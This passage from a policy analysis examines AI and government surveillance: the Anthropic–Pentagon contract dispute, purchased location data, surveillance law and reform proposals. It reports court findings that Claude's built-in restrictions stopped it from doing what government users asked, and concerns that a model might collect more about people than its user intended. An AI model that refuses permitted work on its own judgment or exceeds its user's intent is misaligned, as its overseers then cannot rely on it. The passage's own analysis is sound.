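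*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington majority saw a real risk because restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract covered an overseas military operation. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions on regulation. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and she dissented in September. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling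 widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Lin set aside Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

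Anthropic argued in its October petition that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Neither lawsuit will settle whether the military may use AI to monitor Americans in bulk, since no court has been asked to decide that.

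### What counts as mass surveillance

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal anyway. On this view, the clause's only effect is to give a private company a say in what the law means. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits.

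After Lin's decision, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, made a related argument, stressing the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the department. The worry is reasonable, because "mass" has no agreed threshold. Counterintelligence officers looking for a spy near a naval base, for example, could not tell from the word whether the contract allowed them to analyse the movements of 20,000 phones. A government, unlike a company, also answers to voters and judges for where it draws the line.

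Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. In his emails to Michael, he also questioned Claude's reliability, saying that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He did not accuse the Pentagon of using Claude for such surveillance.

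The two sides therefore mean different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell is largely right that the law forbids it if the term means intercepting Americans' calls and emails in bulk, but not if it includes analysing purchased data about millions of people. Michael told CBS he had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans, but this would not prevent surveillance that those laws allow.

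The news site The Information later published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. He wrote that, near the end of the talks, the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". This is one negotiator's account, written within hours of the ban. If it is accurate, the surveillance talks broke down over purchased data.

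Rivalry with China or Russia does little to explain the Pentagon's position on this clause. The contract already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and the episodes that the judges in Washington cited did not involve surveillance of Americans. Competition better explains why Hegseth wanted quick, unconditional access to the best models and did not want to negotiate exceptions with each supplier. When the Washington court refused to suspend the label in April, it cited a more immediate danger than long-term rivalry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reluctance to manage the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict".

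Critics outside the United States object that Anthropic's limit does not protect them. Amodei explicitly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the company would let the military analyse records about the population of Berlin or São Paulo. The company's two phrases for the limit also cover different people. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" could protect a foreign student in Ohio, while a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" might not.

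One reason to treat domestic surveillance differently from foreign surveillance is that a government can use what it learns about its own voters, journalists and opposition to stay in power, which is harder to do with data on foreigners. American constitutional law draws a similar line. But Amodei's reliability argument applies regardless of nationality. If Claude gathers more about people than its users intend, or misjudges them, the error harms Germans as much as Americans.

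### Data that anyone can buy

The trade in location data behind Amodei's example starts with ordinary phone apps. A weather app or a game sends the phone's location to a company that pays for it, and data brokers combine such feeds and sell access. The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address at night and another on weekdays is easy to match to a person.

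The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. A 1986 law generally forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. Agencies argue that they can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant because brokers sell it willingly and the 1986 law does not cover them. The geofence ruling of June 2026 does not settle whether they can because, like *Carpenter*, it concerned records that a company had to hand over. The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities classifies information that the public can buy as "publicly available", and the department's intelligence units may collect such information for an authorised purpose.

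A panel of advisers to Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, examined intelligence agencies' purchases of commercially available information. Its report, finished in January 2022 and released by Haines's office in June 2023, found that the agencies bought a great deal of this information but did not know exactly how much, or what they did with all of it. The data was useful for intelligence work, but it covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had achieved the same result without compulsion. It warned that someone with access could use the data for blackmail or stalking.

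The advisers recommended an inventory of purchases, common standards and stronger protection for the most sensitive data, but not a warrant requirement. In May 2024 Haines issued a policy along these lines, which the agencies apply to themselves.

Most of what the public knows about the purchases comes from journalists and from the questions of Senator Ron Wyden:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in January 2021 that it bought phone location data. Its staff had received permission to search the American part of it five times in two and a half years.
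- The Department of Homeland Security's immigration and border agencies bought phone locations from a broker called Venntel. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that they had not completed the privacy assessments the law required.
- The NSA confirmed in a letter to Wyden in December 2023 that it bought records of internet traffic inside the United States. It said that it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.
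- The FBI's director said in March 2023 that the bureau had bought location data in the past but had stopped. His successor, Kash Patel, told senators in March 2026 that it was buying commercial data.

These purchases vary widely in scale. Five approved searches in two and a half years is not mass surveillance, but the Defense Intelligence Agency set the approval rule for itself, and the number was low partly because each search took an analyst a lot of work.

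Wyden and the Republican senator Rand Paul introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House Judiciary Committee put the same ban into its 2023 bill to renew Section 702, the law on intercepting foreigners' communications. The House passed the ban as a separate bill by 219 votes to 199 on 17 April 2024, five days after its tied vote on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans. The Senate never voted on it.

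The Biden administration opposed the bill on grounds of security competition, saying that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, so the ban would weaken American agencies without giving Americans any privacy. The point about adversaries became much weaker a week later, when Biden signed a law barring brokers from selling sensitive data to China and other adversaries. The administration also overlooked that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

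### What other companies accepted

By early March 2026 the Pentagon had two other suppliers for its classified systems. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to lawful use in February, before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its agreement on the night of the ban. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, a word loose enough to permit a lot of monitoring. After a public outcry, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed, and within days he announced stronger wording.

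| Company | Permitted use | Term on surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms the Pentagon rejected | Lawful uses other than the two barred ones | No mass surveillance |
| xAI, February | All lawful uses | None reported |
| OpenAI, as amended in March | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data; intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement |
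| Google, April, as The Information reported | Any lawful government purpose | System "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance; no right to veto lawful operations |

In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia.

OpenAI's amended clause explicitly mentions purchased data, which Amodei had raised in his refusal. Days after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that, on paper, covers the issue in dispute. This counts against the claim that the Pentagon could not let any supplier restrict lawful uses, and supports Lin's view that the punishment had more to do with Anthropic's public criticism than with the clause.

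OpenAI's clause is weaker than it looks. It applies "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. It also covers only intentional surveillance, which may leave out Americans whose data turns up in a search for someone else. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but his company had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Google's wording is weaker still, because it describes the system's intended use without committing the buyer to it.

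### What a supplier can enforce

The main advantage of a contract here is that it can restrict legal conduct, since no statute clearly stops an agency from buying data on millions of people and having a model analyse it. It also works without a vote in Congress. A refusal can also inform the public, as Anthropic's did by drawing attention to a practice that had gone on for years with little notice.

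Anthropic's usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a "purely contractual limit", is difficult to enforce because the company cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude. The national security version gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring cannot block anything. If analysts had broken the policy, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Americans whose information was in the data would also have difficulty enforcing it, since they are not parties to the contract and would not know that anyone had broken it.

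Apple and Google were in a stronger position when they refused to support central contact tracing in the pandemic, because their software ran on nearly every phone. An AI company has no such control over a language model that the Pentagon runs on its own servers.

Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse such work. This would block some requests, but a model has access only to the task it is given. If asked which of 500 phones visited two addresses, Claude cannot determine whether the list of phones came from a warrant or a broker, or whether an agency is sending the same request for a million different lists. Such training would also strengthen the Pentagon's complaint, because the judges in Washington treated Claude's refusals as part of the risk.

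A supplier's limit also lasts only as long as the buyer needs that supplier. OpenAI's announcement came within hours of the ban. An agency can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, without negotiating with anyone. And companies revise their own terms, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions in the autumn of 2025. Even so, the government did not quickly give up Claude. Lin noted reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, while Pentagon lawyers were defending the label in court. A company has some bargaining power while its product is better than its rivals' products.

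### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed some rules on AI in intelligence work before the dispute. The annual defence act for 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is effective, safe and lawful, and to develop standards for testing models sold to the public (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, called the framework threadbare beside the guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024. The framework does not bar any kind of surveillance, and agencies checking whether a use is lawful will approve purchased data because they consider it lawful.

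In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, introduced a bill to forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) proposed a more detailed ban in the House that June. It would bar defence spending on AI systems used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, or that would break the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on government records about individuals. The Pentagon would also have to review the risks of AI surveillance and publish an unclassified summary. The amendment defined domestic surveillance as monitoring anyone in the United States, including foreigners, or Americans anywhere. Foreign intelligence work would be exempt.

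Foushee's amendment would bind every supplier and survive a change of contractor, unlike Anthropic's clause. But its main test is whether the police would need a warrant, and the agencies maintain that nobody needs a warrant to buy data. On that reading, the amendment would still largely allow the practice at the centre of the dispute. The Privacy Act would restrict some of it, because it limits the records agencies keep on how Americans use their right to free speech. Closing the gap would require an explicit reference to purchased data, like the one in OpenAI's contract, or the ban that the House passed in 2024.

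Another proposal would protect suppliers rather than the people under surveillance. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), on the July hearing before Lin, mentions language in the next defence spending bill that would bar the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Companies could then refuse terms more safely, though the Pentagon could still give the work to one that accepted them. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits on military AI in the 2027 defence act.

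## Which limits held, and how they apply to AI monitoring

Anthropic's clause lasted only until the Pentagon had other suppliers. Some of the other limits did better, and the eight cases ended as follows:

| Case | What someone refused | Threat named | What followed | Limit used | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American data mining | Total Information Awareness (Congress, 2003) | Terrorism | Same research under new names; phone records collected in secret | Spending ban, 2003; ban on bulk requests, 2015 | Spending ban partly; ban on bulk requests yes |
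| Section 702 | Interception inside the US without individual court orders (1978 law) | Terrorism, later also China, hacking and drugs | Section 702, 2008 | Expiry date | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection can run to March 2027 |
| British communications data | Draft bill (Clegg, 2013) | Crime and terrorism | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Judge's approval | Yes, though looser since 2024 |
| Automated analysis | Police laws in Hesse and Hamburg (court, 2023) | Terrorism and crime | New German laws; French trials renewed | Danger threshold in Germany; end dates in France | Threshold so far; end dates no |
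| Pandemic phone tracking | Central contact records (Germany, 2020) | Disease | Matching on phones; Shin Bet tracing in Israel | App design; Israeli expiry dates and rulings | Design yes; Israeli limits late |
| Police facial recognition | Police use (American cities from 2019; British court, 2020) | Crime | Conditional use in some places; routine live use in Britain | Local votes; court ruling | Some votes; the ruling changed little |
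| EU ban on live facial recognition | All live police use (European Parliament, 2023) | Terrorism, crime, migration | Ban with three exceptions | National law and approval of each use | So far, with little evidence on practice |
| Military AI contracts | Dropping a bar on mass surveillance (Anthropic, 2026) | Rivalry with other states | Agreements with other companies | Supplier's terms | No |

### Why some limits held

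A spending ban covers only what its wording specifies. Congress's 2003 ban named one programme and exempted a classified one, so research continued there. Bans on a method, such as the 2015 ban on bulk requests and the ban on collecting messages that merely mention a Section 702 target, have lasted better. The 2018 version of the second ban let the government restart this collection after notifying Congress, but the 2024 version removed that option. According to an April 2026 report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the government says it has not restarted. A ban on money for AI surveillance would have the same weakness as the 2003 ban, because an agency can use the same general-purpose model to draft memos and to read intercepted messages. Congress would have no separate budget line to cut, so it would have to forbid the analysis itself.

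Sunset clauses force a vote, but issues that have little to do with surveillance may decide the outcome. Masnick and Cushing, who write the technology blog Techdirt, blame the June lapse of Section 702 on President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Others blame his choice of intelligence director. Expiry dates are useful for AI monitoring in one respect, because a power that Congress approved for one generation of models becomes stronger with the next, without any change in the law. But an expiry date that stops collection leaves the stored data in place, and better models can find more in it each year until the agency deletes it.

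Courts have enforced limits that legislatures would not, usually years late. Americans who sue must show that the government watched them, and people whose messages an AI model scanned but did not flag would have no way of knowing it. Wyden's Senate bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, would renew Section 702 and let people sue if they had a reasonable basis to believe that surveillance had violated their rights. The German constitutional court avoids part of the problem by judging what a law permits rather than what the police have done with it.

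Purpose limits held best where breaking them was a crime, as with the Australian contact-tracing app. A similar app in Western Australia had no such penalty, and police took its data. Permitted purposes can also expand lawfully. In 2023 the surveillance court let the NSA search Section 702 data for links between foreign travellers to the United States and terrorism, and in 2024 it let the agency add drug trafficking, which the NSA told PCLOB had been "monumental". With a language model, adding a purpose can take one more line of instructions, so a legal rule may be the only thing that makes an agency ask permission first.

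Approval before use held best in Britain, where the agencies can't act without a judge's signature. The FBI approves searches internally, but under stricter rules since 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each search about an American, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check it afterwards. In the first year, 98.66% of the searches that the FBI identified complied with the rules. Individual approval works for about 7,400 search terms a year. But in the first half of 2021 the FBI ran about 3.2 million such searches, nearly all in a few large batches by one user looking for American victims of a Russian hacking campaign. AI agents could work at that scale every day, and no supervisor could approve their searches one by one. An outside body would have to approve the system and its task, and give a second approval before anyone learned a person's name, as the French rules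 on algorithms require.

Local votes to limit surveillance hold where the council controls the contract and the police cannot borrow the tool from a neighbouring area. Software updates create a new difficulty, because the supplier can add functions the council never voted on. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) argues that Flock promised to read licence plates and built a system that can track dissenters, which goes beyond what a council approved when it voted for plate readers. *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reports a similar gap in Scotland, where the framework for public cameras dates from 2011. Councils could write contracts that permit only named functions and require a new vote for any addition.

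Suppliers' terms held when the buyer had no alternative supplier. Buyers had no alternative to Apple and Google in 2020, but they had alternatives to Anthropic in 2026. Open-weight models make it unlikely that any AI company will be irreplaceable for long.

Limits held best when systems were designed never to collect the data. Nobody could turn the English and Welsh contact-tracing app into a police database, because its server never held a list of contacts. Encrypted messaging offers similar protection. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Such designs also limit AI monitoring, because a model cannot analyze data that nobody has stored. The protection is narrow, though, because email providers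 and similar services can usually read the messages they store, and encryption leaves much of the metadata exposed. A government could also require software on the phone to scan messages before encryption.

### Whether a model's reading counts as a search

Most limits govern how an agency collects data. They do not cover data that it buys or already holds, which is where language models change the most. Limits on searching stored data fill part of this gap, but how much they cover depends on what counts as a search.

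American agencies define a query of Section 702 data as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored material, and a term is usually a keyword or an identifier such as an email address. The strictest rules apply only when the terms are likely to identify a specific American. Three uses of a language model show how much depends on this wording:

- An analyst asks for all messages between a foreign target and a named woman in Ohio. This is a query about an American and needs approval.
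- An analyst asks who in the data is discussing sabotage at ports. This is probably a query, but not one about an American, even if the answer names ten Americans.
- A model reads every message as it arrives and shows analysts those it ranks highest. Nobody has entered a term to retrieve anything, so this may not be a query at all.

The closest known precedent is a drop-down filter in an FBI search system. From 2014, agents who had run a search could use it to pick a person from a list of everyone in contact with the targets and see only that person's messages. The system did not record these choices or prompt agents for a reason. Justice Department reviewers noticed this in August 2024, and in February 2025 the department decided that each choice was a new query. The surveillance court explained in March 2025 that the filter used people's accounts as search terms and "did not merely involve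 the sorting of the results". The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that it records each use. Under the court's distinction, an AI model that ranks messages could count as sorting, although it may single out a person more effectively than the filter did.

Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) notes that the FBI's published count for 2024 leaves out every search made through the filter, so nobody knows the true figure. PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, because the filter nearly always showed part of what the original search had already returned. The staff may be right, but the missing records make that hard to check. The Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department's own investigation found no sign of improper searches through the filter, but this is weak reassurance because the system logged none of those searches.

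According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), the surveillance court ruled in March 2026 on other filtering tools, which narrowed the results without searching for a particular person and so escaped oversight. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA all used such tools. The ruling may be the most relevant American one on when software performs a search, but it is still classified, and EPIC sued for its release on 24 November.

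Agents can also avoid making a query by reading the data themselves. Justice Department officials told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff go through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it, perhaps to avoid the paperwork. Reading by hand is slow, which limits how much they can cover, but an AI model would remove that limit.

The constitutional question is just as open. In *Hasbajrami*, the terrorism case from Brooklyn, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it. The trial judge applied that principle when she later ruled in favour of a warrant, a ruling explained in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation,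 says she drew on *Riley v. California*, the 2014 ruling that police need a warrant to search a phone they have lawfully seized. Neither she nor the surveillance court, which disagrees with her, was considering software that reads everything without being given a name to search for.

The best American argument that a model's reading of private messages is not a search comes from cases about drug-detection dogs. The Supreme Court has held that a dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, since it reveals only whether there are drugs inside. By analogy, a model that discards innocent messages before anyone sees them reveals nothing to the government about the people who wrote them. But officials can use a model to look for much more than drugs, including who is organising a protest. The model also flags some lawful messages by mistake, which a person then reads. The analogy therefore holds only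 for a system that detects one kind of illegal material, very accurately, and keeps nothing else.

European courts now mostly accept that automated analysis can intrude on privacy, so the dispute there is about whether a government can justify it. The European Court of Human Rights treats automated searching as one of the stages at which interception intrudes on private life, and the German court holds that automated analysis affects everyone whose data it uses.

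Wyden's bill would close much of the American gap. Its definition of a query includes searches by "manual or automated means" and searches within results an agency has already retrieved, so it would cover the FBI's filter. It also includes any query with a significant purpose of finding information about Americans or people in the United States, even if no one enters a name. Goitein told The American Prospect (2026) that the definition should apply to any search for Americans' information "no matter where it lives". Both definitions still depend on someone searching. If a model with standing instructions to look for foreign sabotage flagged a man in Detroit, it might fall outside both because its purpose was not to find Americans.

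### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025 at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 that October at $1 and $5. These are 2025 launch prices, and the totals below rise or fall in proportion to the price. The example also assumes that:

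- each person writes 50 messages a day of 15 words each, or about 1,000 tokens
- the model reads 200 tokens of instructions per person and writes a 50-token verdict
- a human analyst reads 250 words a minute and costs $50 an hour, including overheads

For a million people, the model reads 1.2 billion tokens and writes 50 million. The analysts need three minutes per person, or 50,000 hours.

| | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human analysts |
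|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | $60 | $1,200 | $2.5 million |
| Writing verdicts | $20 | $250 | Not counted |
| One day's messages | $80 | $1,450 | $2.5 million |

The same work would take 6,250 people working eight hours without a break, and would cost about 1,700 times as much as using the more expensive model. If the 349,823 foreigners targeted under Section 702 in 2025 wrote as much as the people in this example, the cheaper model could read their messages for about $28 a day and the more expensive one for about $507.

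This estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, transcribing calls and running the model on secure computers. Providers also charge for the reasoning some models do before answering, and 500 extra tokens per person would add $200 or $2,500. Even with these costs, the total would be far below the cost of human readers.

Human review is still expensive. If the model flags one person in 1,000 from a population of a million, analysts need 50 hours to read those 1,000 people's messages, which costs $2,500, more than running either model. If ten people in the million are planning an attack and the model flags all of them, 99% of the 1,000 people flagged are still innocent. If the model flags one person in 100, the review takes 500 hours. A government that reads everyone's messages will be tempted to cut back on the checks that protect innocent people, since they make up most of the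 cost.

### Proposals and their strongest objections

Guariglia told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*). Bills now before Congress contain some such safeguards, and campaigners and regulators have suggested others.

#### Warrants

Wyden's bill would let agencies run searches freely, but they would need a warrant or similar court order to read the contents of messages returned by a search for a covered person. It has exceptions for emergencies, consent and defence against hacking. Neither Wyden's bill nor the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), from Andy Biggs, would protect foreigners abroad, but Wyden's would protect everyone in the United States, including foreigners, while Biggs's refers only to "United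 States persons".

The strongest objection to requiring a warrant is that automated analysis looks for people whom nobody yet suspects. An official cannot show probable cause against an unknown person, and once the model has flagged someone, the best evidence may be the message that the official is not allowed to read. The bill leaves metadata open, which would sometimes be enough to persuade a judge. Where it isn't, the rule would block some real leads, and its supporters have to accept that. Restore the Fourth's *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* (2026) raises a different problem, that AI tools may make a warrant for each query look outdated. That is a reason to add approval of the whole system while keeping the warrant for reading what it finds.

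#### Logs

The same bill would require a record of every query, with its terms, date and justification. It would attribute automated queries to the official who was their "proximate cause", so that nobody could blame the software. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), introduced in April by the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would make the government report every AI system that can read raw data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The report, part of which would be public, would cover each system's developer, training data and testing. The government would also have to notify Congress and the court before giving any new system access, but neither could block it.

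Logs contain only what their designers thought to record, and the FBI's filter ran for ten years before reviewers noticed that it recorded nothing. People also have to review the logs. The FBI's audit team has seven members, and the intelligence director's office concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring within a year. Auditors could use software to sort the logs, and outsiders could check a random sample. But a log of a model's instructions and answers does not show why the model flagged one person and not another.

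#### Limits on linking data

The German test is the most developed rule of this kind because it requires a greater danger as the analysis reveals more. American proposals work more indirectly. Wyden's bill would bar federal police from buying personal data, with exceptions. It would also restrict the use of Section 702 information in criminal, civil and administrative cases, including immigration proceedings. Agencies would generally have to destroy communications about people in the United States within five years unless they contained foreign intelligence. Training a model on those communications could complicate the deletion rule, because deleting the originals does not remove what the model has learned from them.

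The September 2001 attacks are a much stronger argument against limits on sharing suspects' records than against limits on linking the records of people whom nobody suspects. The CIA knew that the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar held an American visa, but did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. Keeping databases separate can lead to deaths, but al-Mihdhar was a named suspect, and sharing his record would easily have passed the German test.

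#### Published error rates

The Metropolitan Police has published its deployment records, and France has published its evaluation of Olympic cameras. Critics have used both, which shows that publication is possible and useful. But in intelligence work nobody knows how many spies a system has missed, and publishing its thresholds could help spies avoid detection. A single error rate can also mislead, as it can with live facial recognition. Agencies could instead plant invented cases in the data to measure misses, and publish the share of flagged people whom analysts cleared. That share would show a great deal about how the system affects people who are not spies, while revealing little to an enemy.

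#### Overseers whom a president cannot dismiss

Three members of PCLOB were dismissed in 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says the board can no longer issue critical reports. PCLOB's staff did produce the April 2026 report, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called a fount of information. But the staff relied on information that the agencies supplied, and most of the findings were favourable.

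A law could protect the members from dismissal without cause, but presidents argue that the Constitution entitles them to remove officials who exercise executive power. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two labour boards out of office while they fought their removal, although the law protected them. If the surveillance court had the power to approve AI systems, instead of only receiving notice of them, the decision would belong to federal judges, whom no president can dismiss because they hold office for life. The judges would need their own technical staff to help them assess the software.

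### Whether strict limits help rival states

Some officials and AI companies argue that a democracy with strict limits would fall behind countries without them. The argument is strongest where a hostile state works through people and companies inside the democracy. During the Russian hacking campaign of 2021, for example, the FBI was searching for Americans to find victims, and requiring a warrant for each of the three million searches would have been unreasonable. PCLOB reports that the agencies other than the FBI used about twice as many search terms about Americans in 2024 as in 2023, mostly because the NSA was responding to terrorist threats and to cyber threats against American infrastructure.

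Some evidence also suggests that rules deter legitimate work. Witnesses told the Justice Department's inspector general they feared that FBI staff were skipping searches they ought to run, because of the forms, the audits and the risk of discipline for a simple mistake. These witnesses relied on anecdotes, and neither the department nor the FBI has systematically studied why searches fell. Most of the searches that stopped may have been unnecessary.

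The evidence that strict limits would do little harm to security is not much stronger. In 2023 the oversight board found that the agencies had not shown their searches about Americans to be nearly as valuable as Section 702 as a whole. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that "the sky has not yet fallen" since the law lapsed in June, but collection has continued, so we can learn almost nothing from the lapse about the effects of strict limits. Wyden's bill addresses the hacking example by exempting defensive cybersecurity from the warrant rule.

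The case that rivals gain an advantage is weak for monitoring a country's own population. Carrozza and colleagues accept that Chinese surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang, but add that people who know the state is watching them may trust it less, which could feed the discontent that surveillance is meant to suppress. The case is stronger for the data needed to train models for foreign intelligence, where British agencies have described delays. Comparing how many foreign agents strict and permissive democracies catch would test the argument more directly, but intelligence services keep most such cases secret.
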